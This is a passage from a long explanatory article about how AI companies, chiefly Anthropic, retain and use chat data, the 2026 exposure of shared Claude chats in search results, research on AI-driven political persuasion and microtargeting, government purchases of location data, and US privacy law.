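| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

The five-year limit applies only to chats that a person starts or resumes after allowing training. If they later turn the setting off, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats for future training, but it can't remove them from models it has already trained. Chats in "incognito" mode are not used for training regardless of the setting. Removing someone's name may not make a long conversation anonymous, just as replacing names with numbers in AOL's search logs did not protect its users.

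Even after a user opts out of training, Anthropic still uses a conversation to improve its models if its safety systems flag it or the user reports it. Rating an answer, for example by clicking the thumbs-down button, counts as feedback, and Anthropic may then store the whole conversation.

Businesses get different terms. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that when companies connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic deletes the inputs and answers within 30 days. It may keep them longer to enforce its rules or comply with the law, and it has agreed to store nothing for some customers. The content of Enterprise accounts is covered by the customer's contract with Anthropic instead of the consumer privacy policy, so an employee may need to ask their employer what happens to their chats.

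Courts can override any of these limits. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI opposed the order, but users who had relied on the delete button had no say in it. The order applied to new conversations until late September.

Anthropic changed its privacy policy several times in 2026. In January it added a link to a separate policy on health data for people who connect health apps to Claude. Larger changes took effect on 8 July. They cover tasks in which Claude works with other companies' apps, and explain that those companies handle the data they receive under their own policies. If someone connects an email account, for instance, the messages Claude retrieves become part of the conversation data Anthropic holds.

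The July policy also covers checks on a user's age or identity. Depending on the method, Anthropic may collect a picture of an identity document, a photo or video of the user, and measurements of their face. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that an outside company, Persona, carries out the checks. A leaked face measurement is more serious than a leaked password because nobody can change their face. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), part of a service that tracks companies' terms, also lists a version effective 10 September, which mainly changed the section on South Korea.

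Anthropic also studies chats for research. Before the midterm elections, it analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). About 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Anthropic published totals rather than information about individual users, but a company that can sort conversations by political subject could use similar methods to choose ads if it ever decided to sell them.

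### The Stanford study of six developers

In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined how six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) handle chats. They wrote a set of questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law and looked for answers in 28 documents, including the companies' main privacy policies, the policies linked from them, and help pages.

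All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic would have been an exception a year earlier. Some companies kept chats indefinitely, and the data could include health information, biometric data and uploaded files. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training. The companies with many products also merged chats with their other data on the same people.

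King and colleagues read what the companies had published but did not inspect their systems. They often wrote "appear to" because the policies were vague, and they counted that vagueness as a finding. A company could do less than its policy allows, since lawyers tend to write permissions broadly, or it could do more and break its own policy, as Avast and General Motors did. Policies also change quickly, and Anthropic has revised its own several times since the study, so the paper is now better evidence of how the industry generally behaves than of any one company's current rules.

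The study supports a narrower version of what Claude told Sanders. AI companies get value from personal data because chats help them improve the products they sell. But that isn't the whole business model of a company like Anthropic, which could stop training on consumers' chats and still charge its business customers.

### Claude chats in Google results

Four months after the video appeared, 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples' Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* reported on 27 July 2026 that strangers could find some users' chats and other material made with Claude in search results. Reddit users had discovered the weekend before that one search phrase brought up a long list of them. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*.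 TechCrunch found files with the names and phone numbers of primary school children.

The total number of conversations that appeared in search results is unknown. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) noted that more than 200 reportedly appeared across at least 25 pages of results, and that some also appeared on Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo.

Claude's chats are private by default, and the exposure affected only those that users had shared. When someone clicks "share", Claude makes a copy of the conversation with a separate web address. Anyone with the address can read the copy, even without a Claude account. Many people probably thought of the link as a private message to a friend or colleague.

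Search engines find pages with crawlers, which follow links from one page to the next. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to open certain pages. It can also send a "noindex" instruction with a page to tell search engines not to list it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found on 27 July that Anthropic was using both for shared chats, and that robots.txt was keeping crawlers from opening the pages and seeing the "noindex" instruction.

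Suppose someone posts a link to a shared chat on a public forum. Google's crawler finds the link but obeys robots.txt and doesn't open the chat, so it never receives the "noindex" instruction. Google can still list the chat's address. This may not be the full explanation, because Search Engine Journal could not establish whether the "noindex" instruction was already there when Google first found the chats.

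Anthropic replied that people control whether they share their conversations and that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats. A spokesperson said the links "are not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". The company told TechCrunch that a link appears in search results only if someone posts it where a crawler can reach it. Schneier on Security's *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026) summed up the company's position as "it's not their problem". Anthropic's account fits how search engines work, but it doesn't explain the conflicting instructions.

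The chats soon disappeared from Google, though many of the links still worked for anyone who had them. On the Monday afternoon, an Axios reporter could still find "artifacts", the apps and documents people make with Claude (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). They included business plans and a document about running a clinical trial.

Forbes reported the same problem with Claude in 2025. Anthropic's reply at the time, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, was almost word for word the one it gave in 2026. A similar problem had exposed nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI removed shared chats from search results in August 2025.

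In its help page *Public links for shared chats*, Anthropic now tells users to "treat a public link as public". Anthropic says there that every shared chat carries a "noindex" instruction, but not whether crawlers are now allowed to open and read the chats. Members of Team and Enterprise accounts can't create public links. Consumers can turn a link off in their settings, but this doesn't remove copies that other people or websites have already saved.

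This didn't require anyone to sell data or build a profile, so it's a separate reason for caution about AI companies from the one Claude gave Sanders.

### What Claude can know about Anthropic

A language model can't open a company database unless someone connects it to one, though some viewers took Claude's answers as an insider's confession. Anthropic says its models can't access their training data after training, so Claude couldn't have checked which web pages it had learned from, let alone what Anthropic had done with Sanders's questions.

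Claude may have described AI companies as if they all sold ads because much of the commentary on technology companies that a model learns from is about Google and Facebook. Anthropic can add facts about itself during later training or in hidden instructions, and a model with a search tool can look up the current privacy policy. In each case the model still relies on what people have written, and it can't check whether the company follows its own rules.

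The information can also be out of date. A model trained on text written before August 2025 would have learned that Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats, which was true at the time. If asked about this in March 2026, it could have repeated the old rule without qualification, months after the new one took effect.

The same limits apply when Claude defends its maker, as it did in Masnick's interview. An Anthropic engineer could describe systems they had worked on, and Congress could question them under oath. Regulators can also demand internal documents. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what they do with personal information from conversations.

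## Does profiling with AI threaten democracy?

AI may well threaten democracy, but there is only weak evidence that it does so in the way Claude described to Sanders. According to Claude, campaigns use profiles to find each voter's weaknesses and send messages that other people never see. Claude said these messages persuade better because they fit the person, and that voters end up without a shared reality. Campaigns do hold detailed data on voters and send different messages to different people. But in most experiments, messages fitted to someone's profile were little more persuasive than a good message written for everyone. There is stronger evidence for Claude's brief remark about governments, because American agencies have admitted buying commercial data about people's movements.

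### What campaigns know about voters

American campaigns start with the voter file, a state's list of its registered voters. It shows each person's name, address and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Many states add date of birth and party registration, and several in the South record race. Companies such as TargetSmart collect these lists, match them to phone numbers and commercial data, and sell access to campaigns.

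Suppose Dana voted in the last two presidential elections but skipped the midterms. A campaign asks a few thousand people on the file whom they support and uses the answers to train a model that scores everyone else, much as a broker scores likely movers. If Dana has a 90% chance of supporting the candidate but only a 40% chance of voting, the campaign will remind her to vote and save its arguments for other people.

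A score like that is much less detailed than the "incredibly specific vulnerabilities" Claude mentioned. In his 2015 book *Hacking the Electorate*, the political scientist Eitan Hersh found that campaigns relied mostly on public records and that consumer data added little. If a state publishes Dana's party registration, a campaign doesn't need to guess it from her grocery purchases. Hersh's research is more than a decade old and commercial data have grown since, but the error rates in brokers' labels suggest his point still holds.

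Data on people's weaknesses exist. The Xandr catalogue included a segment of people who felt they "get a raw deal out of life", which is close to the distrust and financial anxiety Claude listed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites research in which a model with 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. It also cites a 2017 report that Facebook could identify teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless", although the company apparently never offered this to advertisers. So campaigns could probably find some vulnerable voters, but with many mistakes. It is hard to say how often they try, since they rarely publish the segments they buy.

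### What other voters can see

A campaign can upload its list of voters to an ad platform, which matches them to accounts as it would a shop's customers. Each platform decides how narrow the audience may be. Since 2020, Google has let American election advertisers target ads only by age, gender and location, down to the ZIP code, or by the subject of the page where the ad appears. Meta still accepts uploaded lists, but in 2022 it removed many categories based on interests in politics, religion and health. TikTok bans political ads. A campaign that finds these rules too strict can send texts and letters, or buy ads through other companies.

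Claude said the wider public never sees targeted messages. But Meta keeps political ads in a public library for seven years, along with who paid for them and the age, gender and location of the people who saw them. Reporters and rival campaigns use the library, though few ordinary voters do. It also leaves out any list a campaign uploaded to target the ad, so a reader can't tell whether the ad was meant for gun owners or for people behind on their rent.

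Advertisers can also hide who they are. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, posing as an African American group, bought a Facebook ad that told people "Don't go to vote." *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agency picked its audience from Facebook's ready-made interests, including "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X". The ad is an example of what Claude warned about, a hidden message that played on distrust, but the agency targeted it without an AI-built profile of anyone's psychology.

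A campaign writer might produce a few dozen versions of a message, while a language model could produce one for every voter in Ohio at little cost. The campaign could also use the model to argue with each voter by text message, and no ad library would keep a copy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) notes that campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle and that some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

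It is unclear how common this was in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns report their spending to the Federal Election Commission but don't have to say which software wrote a message. Some of the best-publicized AI material was fake video, such as the National Republican Senatorial Committee's October 2025 ad with a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Such a video can mislead people without any data about them.

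### What investigators proved about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British consultancy that promised to sway voters by exploiting their personalities. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, whose Facebook app paid Americans to take a personality quiz. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on users' friends. According to the FTC, the app took data from roughly 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. At least 30 million of them were identifiable Americans.

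The quiz answers and likes trained a model that predicted the personalities of people who had never taken the quiz. The company matched these predictions to voter records. In December 2019, the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people, partly because the app had promised not to collect names. Facebook paid $5 billion that year to settle the FTC's case over its privacy failures, and the UK's Information Commissioner fined it £500,000.

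The misuse of data is therefore well established, but none of these decisions found that it changed any votes. The Information Commissioner, whose staff had seized the company's servers and examined its models, told Parliament in October 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. Some of its employees had doubted the predictions. The company may also have exaggerated its claim to have 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans.

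The commissioner found no sign that the company had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party. Simchon and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the company had been involved in the Vote Leave campaign. Vote Leave hired a different firm, AggregateIQ, a Canadian company with business ties to Cambridge Analytica's parent. Cambridge Analytica did work for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but the campaign's staff later said they had relied mainly on the Republican Party's data. A British parliamentary committee judged that targeting people's "fears and the prejudices" contributed to a "democratic crisis", but it didn't measure the effect on votes either.

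### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

To learn what a profile adds, researchers have to compare a tailored message with the best single message for everyone. Comparing it with no message shows only that messages work. If they compare it with a message written for the opposite kind of person, the tailored one may do better because the other was a bad fit.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues made the right comparison before chatbots were in wide use, in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). In 2022 they showed more than 23,000 people one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used a model to learn which ads worked best on which kinds of people. In a second round with over 5,000 people, some saw the ad that had done best overall, some saw a random ad, and others saw the ad the model chose for them.

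*Study*, MIT News' account of the research, reports that choosing an ad by one trait, such as party, could make it 70% more effective than the best single ad. If the best single ad moved opinion by two points, the targeted ad would move it by 3.4. But adding more traits, such as age or moral values, brought no further benefit, and the advantage varied a lot between the two policies. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that targeting is often worthwhile but "it's clearly not mind control". Many states' voter files already list party, so a campaign could get this advantage without buying data from a broker.

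Language models made it possible to write a new message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 do this for thousands of Americans, using up to nine facts they had given about themselves. Other people got a message that GPT-4 had written without knowing anything about them, or one tailored to the wrong traits. Each message had about 200 words. The table shows how many percentage points each type moved opinion, compared with a control group:

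| Issue | Tailored | Untailored | Tailored to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The untailored message did significantly better on China and NATO, and the other differences between tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance. Messages based on nine facts worked no better than messages based on one. GPT-4's messages against stronger digital privacy rights persuaded many people, with or without tailoring.

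The last column matters for campaigns that buy data, because brokers' profiles are often wrong about basic facts such as age, and the NATO message lost most of its effect when it was tailored to the wrong kind of person. Almost all of these experiments use information participants supplied themselves, so they probably overstate what a campaign could achieve with purchased profiles.

Matching messages to personality has produced more positive results. Simchon and colleagues tested openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty. In four studies, one with 440 people in the UK and three with about 800 each, participants rated ten political ads from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. They gave slightly higher ratings to ads that matched their personality. The effect was clear for real Facebook ads and smaller for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten. For ads rewritten by the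 older GPT-3, it could have been due to chance.

Simchon and colleagues estimated that matching could win over an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. That figure comes from a simulation of how many ratings would cross the middle of the scale. It doesn't count changed votes, and the studies compared better and worse matches without looking for the best single ad. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages, including political appeals, for different psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that their own result doesn't rule out an advantage from tailoring.

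Simchon and colleagues had suggested alerting people to ads that matched their personality suspiciously well. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later tested pop-up warnings in three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, and the matched ads kept their persuasive advantage. If tailoring does work, telling people about it may not protect them much.

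### Tailoring in conversation

The most widely quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, either with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates with a human who knew nothing about them.

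That comparison changes both the debater and the use of personal data. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 with the data also did better than GPT-4 without it, by a statistically significant margin. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, gives a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The paper still contained the stronger claim in March, when Sanders posted his video.

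A much larger study narrows the range. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models, across 707 political issues. They tested three kinds of tailoring: giving models a participant's opinion and reasons for it, training models on tailored conversations, and using another model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point.

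Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. So one line of instructions, which requires no personal data, could gain a campaign about five times as much as tailoring, if the campaign accepted some false claims.

The studies probably disagree for several reasons. Some measured opinions, while others measured how persuasive an ad seemed. The strength of the untailored message also matters, because a weak one is easy to beat. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, but much research finds that political messages move most groups in similar ways. Hackenburg and Margetts add that a model may rely on stereotypes about what, for example, young Democrats want to hear, and put off the many who don't fit them.

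In a conversation, a profile may also be partly redundant. If Dana tells a chatbot that she opposes a new housing development because of traffic, the chatbot can talk about traffic without having bought her location history. The "untailored" chatbots in these experiments could already adapt this way, so the extra data had less to add. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear benefit from either tailoring or conversation. In two experiments, the AI's messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and a single generic message did about as well as the alternatives. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the research on tailoring as mixed.

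Newer models have become more persuasive even without profiles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders, though the studies varied widely. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, so part of the difference may come from the extra time people spent with the chatbot.

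Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against people who argue professionally or competitively. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants, the AI beat every group, including champion debaters, whom it outperformed by 4.6 points. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of relevant information quickly.

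Claude may therefore have been right that AI can change political opinions on a new scale but wrong about the importance of personal data. If so, a strict privacy law could stop brokers from selling segments to campaigns and still leave a chatbot almost as persuasive as before. Labels may not solve the problem either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved opinions on policies by 9.74 points on average, and telling people an AI had written them made no significant difference.

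### From experiments to elections

People in these experiments are paid to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Real voters can delete a text or scroll past an ad, and they hear from the other side. An opinion on tuition fees is usually easier to change than a vote for president, because most people already know which party they prefer. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's persuasive effect in general elections was zero.

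Effects can also fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained. That is a substantial share, but campaigns would first have to keep people's attention for several minutes.

The factors that change what people do may differ from those that change what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Most of the increase in signing came from people who already supported the cause.

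Profiles might still be useful in a way that the tailoring experiments don't test. A campaign might gain little by rewriting its argument for Dana but a lot by finding out that she agrees with it and rarely votes. In a large field experiment in 2020, an $8.9 million program showed ads against Trump to some of two million voters in battleground states. The program didn't change overall turnout, but turnout rose by about 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Differences this small could still matter in a very close state.

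Kim and colleagues looked for the opposite effect, that hidden ads keep people from voting. They recorded the Facebook ads that thousands of volunteers saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and matched the volunteers to official turnout records. They counted ads that called for a boycott or gave false voting information, but also ads that promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate from the viewer's own side. Non-white voters in battleground-state counties with large minority populations received the most of these ads.

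After adjusting for 35 characteristics, the researchers found that 65.9% of the people who saw such ads voted, compared with 67.8% of those who didn't. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared the people who saw such ads only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen no political ads. Facebook also chooses viewers partly by predicting how they will respond, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers say the effect amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. But that is 1.9% of the voting-age population, which would make sense only if every adult had seen the ads.

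Another experiment tested the overall effect of political ads on social media. Working with Meta, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 election, they removed political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group. This made no detectable difference to turnout, opinions of the candidates or knowledge of politics. Most ads for presidential candidates had gone to the candidates' own supporters, often to ask for money. An average over so many people could hide the effect of a few harmful ads on a small group, the kind of effect Kim and colleagues were trying to find.

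### Do voters lose a shared reality?

In the last step of Claude's argument, voters end up "living in different information worlds". If targeted ads did much to cause this, removing them in the 2020 experiment should have changed what people knew, but it didn't. Feeds could have a stronger effect because they determine most of what people see on social media, while political ads are a small part of it.

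In 2023, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues analyzed data on 208 million American Facebook users and found that liberals and conservatives saw largely separate political news stories. The separation came partly from the feed and partly from people's choices of friends, pages and groups. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that the typical user got about half of their posts from sources that shared their politics and about 15% from sources on the other side.

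It is harder to show that the feed's choices change what people believe. During the 2020 campaign, Nyhan's team cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a random group of users and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. In a related experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's ranking, and found no significant change in polarization or political knowledge after three months.

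Meta took part in these studies and had a stake in the results. Other researchers later pointed out that the company had temporarily changed its ranking to reduce misinformation during the election, which could have made the ordinary feed look less harmful. Three months is also short compared with the years people had already spent on Facebook.

Experiments conducted on X without needing the company's cooperation found larger effects. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported on a browser extension that reordered the feeds of about 1,250 people. When it showed fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic principles, people's feelings towards that party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale within ten days. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026 that switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm moved some of their political views to the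 right. Switching others from the algorithm to a chronological feed had no comparable effect, perhaps because they already followed accounts that the algorithm had recommended.

Television can divide people without profiling them. In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learned things that Fox had covered very little, and changed some of their beliefs about COVID-19 and the candidates. Everyone who watches Fox sees the same broadcast, so profiling can't be the only cause of "different information worlds". Social media feeds probably add to the division, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

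### Governments that buy data

Claude also told Sanders that governments with detailed profiles have power over people. A government can use a profile without persuading anyone. A campaign that sends Dana an ad about the wrong issue wastes a few cents, but if an agency mistakenly links her to her neighbor's phone, she could face an investigation because that phone was near a crime or a protest.

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Government agencies have argued that they can buy similar records from a data broker without one. The broker Venntel sold immigration and border agencies access to its location data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and had searched the American portion of that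 data five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency confirmed in a letter to Wyden, released in January 2024, that it bought some records of Americans' internet use.

In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without following the department's privacy policies. One employee had used the data to track coworkers. ICE bought access to another phone-tracking tool in 2025, as 404 Media reported that fall.

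The FBI's position has also changed. In March 2023, its director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the bureau had bought location data in the past but wasn't doing so at the time. In March 2026, the same week as the Sanders video, his successor, Kash Patel, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the FBI does buy commercially available information and had gained valuable intelligence from it. Wyden asked him to promise not to buy Americans' location data, but Patel did not make that promise. In its article on Sanders and Claude, Gizmodo wrote "Just ask the Director of the FBI" as evidence that data collection is no secret.

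Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the same issue a few weeks earlier. In February 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such surveillance, which it said was already illegal. In a public statement, Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI could turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

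Amodei was defending his company's position in a negotiation, but his description of the purchases matches the agencies' own statements. It also resembles what Claude told Sanders about companies combining data from many sources. Neither statement is evidence that an American agency has used a language model in this way, and agencies would probably keep such a program secret.

Clearer examples come from abroad. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran had used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, one consultant working for the national security authorities had used Claude to build a system for collecting mobile phone data.

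## Do people consent, and what does the law limit?

Claude was right that most Americans agree to terms of service without reading them, but exaggerated slightly in saying they "have no idea" what happens to their data. Claude also told Sanders that technology was outpacing regulation. That is truer of Congress, which has never passed a general privacy law, than of the states. Twenty-three states have one, and Californians can tell hundreds of data brokers to delete their records with a single request. Even so, American companies can usually collect and sell data until someone objects.

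### What people read before they agree

Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 5,101 American adults. About 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their personal data, up from 59% in 2019, and 73% felt they had little or no control over it. According to MediaPost's *Many Americans Still Don't Know What Companies Do With Their Data*, 56% told Pew they frequently click "agree" without reading, and 69% see privacy policies as just something to get past.

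Some people may not like to admit this, so 56% is probably too low. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen avoided this problem in a 2014 paper by tracking what 48,154 visitors did on the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Nearly three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though reading it properly would have taken about half an hour. About 98% missed terms that let NameDrop share their data with the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment. The students had little reason to be careful because they were joining the site for university research, but the shoppers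 in the earlier study, who were spending their own money, read even less.

In a 2023 survey, Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked 2,014 adults 17 true-or-false questions about how companies use data and what the law allows. They found that 77% got nine or fewer right. Random guessing would give eight or nine, although people could also answer "don't know", which counted as wrong. Only about a third knew that an online shop can legally charge people different prices depending on where they are.

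Skipping the policies is understandable. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that a typical American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. Readers also can't negotiate the terms they object to. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said he often scrolls quickly through policies and automatically clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

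### Why consent to an app doesn't cover resale

To give informed consent, a person needs to know who will get the data and what they will do with it. Suppose Dana's weather app asks for her location, and she says yes because she wants a forecast for her street. The app also passes her location to a broker, which licenses her profile to a moving company and later to a government agency. The broker might not have had those customers yet when Dana tapped "allow", in which case even a careful privacy policy couldn't have named them.

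The policy probably did mention sharing data with "partners", and American courts often enforce online terms that people accepted without reading. Dana's consent may therefore be legally valid without being informed. It is also hard to take back, because deleting the app stops it from collecting more data but doesn't recall the copies already sold. The broker may even infer something Dana never told anyone, such as an illness.

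People often answer differently when the question is clear. By most industry estimates, fewer than half of iPhone users agree when an app asks to track them across other companies' apps and websites. They can refuse and still use the app, so their answer is better evidence of what they want than a click on a long contract.

### Cookie banners and opt-out signals

European websites have asked for consent to cookies for years, and the design of the banner strongly affects how people answer. In 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues tested several designs on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Their results implied that fewer than 0.1% of people would agree to third-party cookies if they had to select them themselves. The following year, in an experiment with only 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first screen raised acceptance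 by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Rejecting cookies doesn't always stop a website from collecting data. In 2024, Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues at ETH Zurich examined 97,000 websites popular in the European Union. Of the sites that let visitors reject cookies, 65.4% probably collected their data anyway.

To replace repeated questions, several American states require companies to obey an opt-out signal. The user turns on a browser setting once, and the browser tells every site not to sell or share their data. Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025, and 12 seemed to ignore the signal. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer the setting. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy regulator opened public comment on detailed rules for these signals (CalPrivacy, 2026).

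### Why Congress hasn't passed a general law

Federal privacy laws cover particular kinds of data, such as credit reports, medical records and data on children under 13. The main medical privacy law applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers but not to most health apps. About eight in ten people in Turow's survey didn't know that the law doesn't stop those apps from selling health data to marketers.

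Congress came closest to a general privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, and another bipartisan proposal failed in 2024. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a privacy lawyer says some past bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states didn't want Congress to override their states' laws.

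House Republicans introduced the latest major proposal, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. The bill would let people see which categories of data a company collects, correct or delete their data, and opt out of targeted ads and sales of their data. Companies would need permission in advance only for sensitive data. According to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*, individuals couldn't sue, and companies would get at least 45 days to fix a violation before the authorities took action.

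The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. Republicans said at the June hearing that people's protection shouldn't depend on where they live. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that the bill would take away Californians' right to delete their data from all brokers in one step. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the chance of a general law passing by the end of the year "vanishingly small". This Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

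A much newer bill, the Federal Data Stewardship Act, concerns the government's own use of data. Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced it on 3 December. She said it would let Americans hold the Trump administration accountable for disregarding their privacy (Congresswoman April McClain Delaney's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026).

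### What the state laws grant

California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed theirs in 2026, bringing the total to 23, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). Oklahoma's and Louisiana's laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, Alabama's until May 2027, and Vermont's until 2028.

Most state consumer privacy laws let people see, correct, delete and download their data, and opt out of targeted ads, the sale of their data and some kinds of profiling. Many also require consent before a company uses sensitive data, such as health records or precise location. Companies in other states have to comply if they do business with a state's residents. But Solove (2026) points out in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that most of the laws exempt small businesses,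 and all exempt data that certain federal laws already cover.

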